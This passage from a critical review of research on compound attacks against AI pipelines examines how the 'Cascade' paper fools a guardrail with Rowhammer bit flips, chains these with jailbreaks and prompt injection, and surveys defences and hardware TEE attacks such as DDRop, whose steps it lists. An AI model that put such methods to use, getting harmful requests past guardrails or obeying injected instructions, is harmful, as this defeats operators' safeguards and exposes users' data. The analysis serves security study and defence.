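The numbers *Cascade* takes from other work don't seem to measure that either. For some of its rates, it uses 99.3% instead of 97.3% and attributes the figure to *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, in which Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in image classifiers by flipping one bit. The closest match in that paper is 99.33%, which is how often the altered model put test images with a hidden trigger in the attacker's chosen class. If that is the source, the figure describes what happened after the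 flip had succeeded.

*Cascade* cites *Phoenix* (Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues, 2026), which describes an attack on DDR5 memory, for the 97.3% figure but doesn't specify which result it means. Solca (2025), in *Researchers discover critical DDR5 RAM vulnerability codenamed Phoenix that avoids Rowhammer mitigations*, reports that one exploit worked on all the memory modules tested, another on 73% and a third on 33%, but these figures don't measure the chance of flipping a chosen bit.

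A query is also a harder target than a weight because it is in memory only while the guardrail examines it. Weights stay in memory for as long as the model runs, so Li and colleagues could find a weak cell and then move the target weight onto it. In GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues had access to all of the GPU's memory, but they recovered a secret key in only 44 of 1,000 attempts when the key lasted about 0.6 milliseconds. A guardrail holds a query for longer than that, but probably not for the 17 seconds that the GPU takeover required.

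The second number, 0.82, is the share of 50 harmful prompts that got past the guardrail after the corruption. With so few prompts, the true rate could be anywhere from 69% to 90%. The other two methods had success rates of 72% and 94%, and the one that reached 94% needed the least precision. The most useful result in the case study is that an attacker who can disturb a guardrail's memory doesn't need much precision to fool it.

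The last 0.82 is the jailbreak rate, which the paper's text gives as 80%. Both versions refer to 41 successful prompts, and 41 out of 50 would be 82%. Each jailbreak took about two hours to compute on four GPUs and required the model's weights. To attack a private model, the attacker would have to prepare the text on a public one and hope that it also works on the private one. *Cascade* cites earlier work to support this kind of transfer. The only generator the case study names is Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has one billion parameters, so the rate is weak evidence about the much larger models in commercial systems.

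Multiplying the rates also assumes that the two attacks succeed independently. But the same request has to get past the guardrail and jailbreak the generator, and some requests may make both harder. If 41 of 50 prompts pass each test, the number that pass both could be from 32 to 41, or 64% to 82%. Independence would give 67%. Running both tests on the same prompts would have shown how many pass both.

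The formula has no term for the chance of crashing the enhancer or of getting onto the victim's machine. Banerjee and colleagues never measured how often the crash works. If it worked half the time, the 65% figure would fall to 33%. The chain also does not deal with a guardrail that checks the answer, although *Cascade* includes one in its description of a typical pipeline. That guardrail would check the harmful text even if the first one had missed the request.

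The attack chain's success rate also lacks a baseline. In a separate test in the same paper, the guardrail stopped 63% of the harmful queries that the generator had failed to refuse. The other 37% got through without tampering, so the chain accounts for only part of its measured success.

The abstract of *Cascade* mentions a second demonstration, in which a manipulated database makes an agent send private data to a malicious application, but the paper has no measurements for it. The closest material in the paper is short descriptions of the SQL injection chain, which spreads false information, and of the malicious package that sends out queries.

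### Sharing a machine with the victim

An ordinary jailbreak needs only query access. The *Cascade* attacker also needs an unpatched flaw in the enhancer, knowledge of the pipeline and a program on the same physical machine as the guardrail, so calling this a weaker threat model is hard to justify. The attack does get past defences that would stop many ordinary jailbreaks.

It is unclear how many attackers can get onto the victim's machine. Banerjee and colleagues cite research in which attackers did this in public clouds. Li and colleagues, however, rate the practical risk of their own attack as low, partly because it needs the model's weights and partly because getting onto the victim's machine may be difficult. In *Cascade*, Banerjee and colleagues use the success rate of Li and colleagues' attack without including that warning.

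Longer chains are also more likely to fail, since every step has to work. A chain of three independent steps that each succeed 80% of the time succeeds about half the time. An attacker with several options for each step can recover some of the lost reliability. *Cascade* lists flaws that could replace the one used to crash the enhancer, including some in TensorFlow and Kubernetes.

Banerjee and colleagues also suggest replacing Rowhammer with an out-of-bounds write in the guardrail's own software. They didn't test this, but it could matter more than the version they present. An attacker who could trigger the write by sending a request, as with the 2025 Triton flaw, would no longer need to share a machine with the victim or find a weak memory cell. The chain would instead depend on unpatched software, which is much easier to find.

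## Countermeasures and what they leave exposed

A patch removes one known flaw. Banerjee and colleagues (2024) recommend defences against whole classes of flaw but don't measure how well any of them works in a compound system. The most practical way to judge these defences is to ask which attack step each one removes.

### Software defences

Supply-chain checks block malicious packages, which can send users' queries to an attacker or mark a model's layers for a timing attack. Operators can verify who published each package, remove those they don't use, and watch for names that imitate popular ones. Banerjee and colleagues also cite Amalfi, a tool that detects malicious packages by using machine learning and by trying to rebuild packages from their source code. It was built for npm, the JavaScript registry, but most AI software is in Python and C++. The checks also slow updates and don't catch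 mistakes by legitimate developers, such as the flaws in Triton and Langflow.

Access control probably takes the least effort of these defences. Giving the pump assistant a read-only database account breaks the SQL injection chain, though someone has to keep the permissions up to date as the pipeline changes. The account can still leak every document it can read, unless each query is limited to what the employee asking is allowed to see. Banerjee and colleagues also advise programmers to declare secret variables "private", which helps much less because this is mostly a naming convention in Python and an out-of-bounds read bypasses it in C++.

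Banerjee and colleagues recommend checking inputs for query length, malicious search patterns and database commands. Such checks work well for databases, because software can send the command and the user's words separately. A language model receives its instructions and the retrieved documents as one stream of text, so no filter can reliably separate them. Banerjee and colleagues also suggest that exhaustive testing would eliminate unknown behaviour in a model. Nobody can test every input, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 10^47 inputs of just ten tokens.

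Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most out-of-bounds accesses and use-after-free errors. Adopting them would mean rewriting a huge amount of C and C++, and the new code would still call libraries such as cuDNN, which Rust can't check. The 2024 paper also presents these languages as a remedy for poor access control, but a programmer can forget a permission check in any language. In the meantime, operators can turn on older protections that make memory errors harder to exploit, such as placing data at random addresses. These are common on ordinary processors, and Banerjee and colleagues want them on GPUs too.

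A sandbox limits what a hijacked component can reach. It slows the system somewhat, and someone must decide what each tool may do. But sandboxes on one machine still share its memory chips, so a Rowhammer attack in one can corrupt memory in another. Giving a pipeline its own machines would keep outside tenants away but leave some capacity idle.

Monitoring system health and regularly saving copies of a model limit the damage from crashes. The orchestration software can move work off a failing machine, but if the restarted program has the same flaw, the attacker can crash it again. In the *Cascade* case study, the pipeline kept running without its query enhancer. An operator could refuse all requests while the enhancer is down, but then the same crash would take the whole service offline. Monitors also depend on accurate records, and in *GPUThor* the log recorded the triple bit flip as a successful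 repair.

### Hiding what the hardware reveals

Cache timing attacks only work if the attacker and victim share a cache. One defence, DAWG, reserves part of the cache for each program, so each program has less to use. Another, ScatterCache, randomises where data goes, so the attacker can't easily tell which data the victim used. Either would hinder Cache Telepathy. Its "flush and reload" version also fails if the operating system stops sharing one copy of the maths library between customers, but separate copies use more memory.

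Programs on the same machine also share the links between devices. An operator can disguise traffic on these links by sending data at a steady rate, but this wastes bandwidth. In 2024, Banerjee and colleagues knew of no defence against attacks that measure how much data a model sends after dropping the zeros.

Constant-time execution is meant to stop a calculation's duration from revealing something about its data, as happens on some processors that finish sooner when a number is zero. Intel and Arm offer modes in which certain instructions always take the same time, and Banerjee and colleagues recommend turning off shortcuts that depend on the data. Skipping zeros is one of the main ways to speed up a model, so turning it off can slow the model considerably. Constant-time execution also doesn't hide how many operations run, which Cache Telepathy counts.

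### Encrypted, unchanged and fresh

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area meant to keep data secret even from the machine's operator. It can also produce an attestation, a signed report of which software it started. The 2024 paper proposes a template for AI hardware that combines TEEs with encrypted links and reliable storage, and gives Nvidia's confidential computing as an example. But Banerjee and colleagues write in *Cascade* that Intel TDX, AMD SEV and Nvidia's confidential computing do not stop tampering, because they lack data integrity protection.

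Encryption keeps data secret, but it doesn't prove that the data is unchanged. If an attacker flips a bit in encrypted memory, the processor decrypts the block to garbage and carries on. To detect this, the processor can store an authentication tag with each block, computed from the data with a secret key. The attacker can't compute a valid tag for new data, but they can save an old block with its old tag and restore both later. To detect that, the processor also needs a version number that the attacker can't roll back.

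| Attacker's action | Encryption only | Encryption and tag | Encryption, tag and version number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads memory | Sees scrambled data | Sees scrambled data | Sees scrambled data |
| Flips a bit | Processor uses garbage | Alarm | Alarm |
| Restores an old block | Processor uses old data | Processor uses old data | Alarm |

A server with 64 GB of memory in 64-byte blocks needs about a billion version numbers, too many to keep on the processor. They have to be stored in ordinary memory and protected there, usually by a tree of further tags and numbers. If each node covers eight others, the tree has ten levels, and a single memory access may require several others. The 2024 paper cites MGX, a design for AI accelerators that avoids this by generating the numbers on the processor. The TEEs on large cloud servers do not provide this guarantee.

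### DDRop

De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, exploited this gap with a small circuit board that fits between a server's processor and a memory module. The parts cost $159. The attacker needs one short visit to the machine, plus control of its hypervisor and its BIOS (the firmware that starts it). Against Intel TDX, the attack goes like this:

1. The attacker starts their own protected virtual machine and prepares a piece of memory with data encrypted under that machine's key.
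2. Intel's firmware sets up a new page table in that memory and writes empty entries over the old data.
3. The board causes an error in each write command and blocks the alert. The memory module discards the command, and the processor never learns of it.
4. The old data decrypts correctly, so the processor uses it as a page table. The attacker's virtual machine can now reach any address in memory.

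In TDX's default mode, the attacker can then corrupt the settings of a victim's virtual machine. The corrupted settings decrypt to noise, which has a 50% chance of switching on debug mode. If that happens, the hypervisor can copy the victim's memory in readable form and put the original settings back.

TDX also has a stronger mode with cryptographic integrity checks, which stops tampering with other customers' machines. The attacker can still overwrite their own machine's launch measurement, which records the software it started with. A machine with a backdoor then passes attestation as trusted. A hospital that checks the attestation before sending patient records would send them to the attacker.

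The *Cascade* claim is therefore too broad. TDX's stronger mode checks integrity, and AMD's SEV-SNP controls which software may write to each page of memory, but neither verifies that the data is current. Encryption would also hinder *Cascade*'s own attack on the guardrail, because a flipped bit would scramble a whole block of the request instead of changing one chosen word. The least precise version of that attack might still work, because it only needs a large wrong value in roughly the right place.

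### Mior and Skyfall

DDRop requires a visit to the data centre. Two attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP, published in November 2026, don't.

XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on the chip's security co-processor as the server starts up. The co-processor fills in a table that records who owns each page of memory. The attacker reroutes those writes to a graphics card, which can return the expected values if the co-processor checks them. Start-up finishes without errors, but part of the real table stays blank, so the hypervisor can rewrite the protections. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the ETH Zurich team could read and change a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts, and could forge attestation reports. The team tested one AMD Zen 5 processor.

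Skyfall only reads data. To save time, an AMD processor uses a short hash of an item's address to guess where the item is in its cache. The hypervisor first makes a virtual machine fail to start, which leaves part of the machine's saved state in the cache. *SKYFALL* explains that an attacker can then choose an address of their own whose hash matches that of the protected data's address, and the processor briefly uses the wrong item. *SKYFALL* reports recovering a disk-encryption key this way on a test machine altered to pause at the right moment, and says that a real attacker could step through the program instead.

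| Attack | Access needed | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| DDRop | Hypervisor, BIOS and a short visit to the machine | Read and change memory, forge attestation |
| Mior | Hypervisor, BIOS and a device such as a graphics card | Read and change memory, forge attestation |
| Skyfall | Hypervisor | Read saved state and keys |

Mior's extra requirement means little for AI, since AI servers are full of graphics cards.

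AMD has issued fixes for both of the November attacks on its processors, in firmware and microcode dated 12 August. It planned to give server makers the full platform updates in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior. Cloud customers can't install the updates themselves, so they have to rely on the provider, the party that a TEE is supposed to protect them from. They can, however, refuse to use a machine whose attestation lists old firmware.

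In practice, the manufacturers promise protection from the provider's software but not from physical attacks. TEE.fail, a 2025 attack, used a device costing under $1,000 to monitor the memory bus. The Hacker News (2025) reported that it recovered secret keys from Intel and AMD TEEs, even with AMD's ciphertext hiding turned on. The stolen keys also undermine attestation for Nvidia's confidential computing, which the 2024 paper used as the model for its template. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope, and Intel (2025) maintained its earlier position that they are. The DDRop team told both companies about its attack before publishing, but a fix looks unlikely under these policies.

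They also leave customers to defend against many side channels themselves. After researchers showed that a malicious host could trace memory accesses in TDX, Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) advised customers to prevent such leaks in their own software. That is hard for a vector database because it normally reads different entries for different queries.

Attestation also has a weakness that involves no broken hardware. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar found that an attacker can divert a connection to a compromised machine after the client has verified a genuine one. They tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, but none prevented the attack, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). Affected products include Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp.

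Trusted execution environments (TEEs) block some attack steps. An administrator can't simply dump a protected machine's memory, and restarting the machine to read what is left in memory yields only encrypted data. But a TEE protects software from the machine it runs on, not from the software's own flaws, so a LangChain bug or a prompt injection works just as well inside one.

### Labels that follow the data

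Information-flow control labels data and blocks flows that the labels forbid. Banerjee and colleagues suggest labelling confidential entries in vector databases so that they can't reach untrusted components. The best-known system of this kind for language-model agents is CaMeL, described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025).

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to email the pump's warranty terms to a customer, and a retrieved document contains a hidden instruction to send the customer list to a stranger.

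1. One model sees only the employee's request and writes a short program: find the terms, look up the address, send the email.
2. Another model, which has no access to tools, extracts the terms from the document. It reads the hidden instruction but has no means of carrying it out.
3. An interpreter runs the program and keeps a label on every value, recording where it came from and who may see it.
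4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. It stops the email if the recipient may not see something in it.

On AgentDojo, a set of tasks for testing agents against prompt injection, CaMeL solved 77% with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens. This tradeoff is reasonable for an agent that can send money or email, though perhaps not for one that only answers questions.

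CaMeL's guarantee holds only if the interpreter, the policies and everything beneath them work correctly, including Python, the operating system and the memory that holds the labels. An attacker who takes over the host, as in GPUBreach, can relabel a secret as public. CaMeL also doesn't stop a false document from producing a false answer. If the document falsely says that the warranty excludes cracks, the assistant can repeat this to the employee without any forbidden data flow. Banerjee and colleagues recognise that existing systems overlook attacks from lower layers and propose extending the labels into the hardware, but leave this to future research.

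### Adding up privacy budgets

Differential privacy limits how much a program's output can depend on any one person's record. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single record. A randomised program M has a privacy budget of ε if, for every set S of possible outputs,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

With a privacy budget of 1, adding or removing one patient's record can make any result at most e (about 2.7) times as likely. A smaller budget gives more privacy but usually less accuracy.

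Banerjee and colleagues propose adding up the budgets of a pipeline's components, which gives a valid upper bound on the pipeline's total budget. If one component has a budget of 1 and another a budget of 2, a record can change the probability of their combined output by a factor of at most e^1 × e^2 = e^3, so the total is at most 3. If the two components use different patients' records, the total is only 2, because no record affects both.

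Adding up privacy budgets works only if every component has one, and most don't. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues showed what can happen when one doesn't in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2024), which Banerjee and colleagues cite. Some systems have a filter that stops a model from repeating its training data word for word. An attacker can guess a sentence, ask the model to repeat it and see whether the filter blocks it. In the simplest case, the filter blocks the sentence with probability 1 if it is in the training data and 0 if it isn't. The definition of differential privacy then requires 1 ≤ e^ε × 0, which no finite ε satisfies. The system's total budget is therefore infinite, however carefully the engineers trained the model.

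Components that act before training can do similar damage. Developers often remove near-duplicates from their data first, so one record can determine whether ten others stay in. The training guarantee covers a change of one record. If ten records change, a privacy budget of 1 becomes 10, and the factor rises from 2.7 to about 22,000.

Differential privacy is even less suited to RAG. It limits how much any single record can affect the output, but the pump assistant has to quote a particular document accurately. A privacy budget is useful for training on patient records, but a database of company documents needs access control instead. The budget also covers only the outputs included in the privacy analysis, so it doesn't protect training data that an attacker reads directly from memory.

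### Scoring severity

With so many partial defences, operators have to decide what to fix first. Banerjee and colleagues call for a severity score that accounts for the access an attacker needs and the value of the asset. A remote attack would score higher than one that needs physical access, and stealing a model's weights would score higher than learning its architecture.

They refer to CVEs as a measure of severity, but a CVE number only identifies a flaw. The usual severity score is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10 and already covers much of what they ask for. Intel gave a score of 7.0 to CVE-2026-20885, a flaw in its TDX software. The attack is complex and requires local access and high privileges, which lowers the score, but it could seriously harm confidentiality and integrity, which raises it. Organisations can adjust scores for the value of their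 own assets, but CVSS has no entry for whether the attacker knows a model's weights or how often a jailbreak works.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has been developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System to fill part of this gap. It combines a CVSS score with a rating for the traits that make an agent riskier, such as its autonomy and its access to tools. It is of little help with hardware problems such as bit flips and cache leaks.

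Combined attacks are harder to score. A bug that crashes an optional query enhancer looks minor, so an operator might leave it unpatched for months, but it is the first step in the *Cascade* chain. The CVSS guidelines allow analysts to score several flaws together as a chain, but analysts can do this only once someone has discovered the chain.
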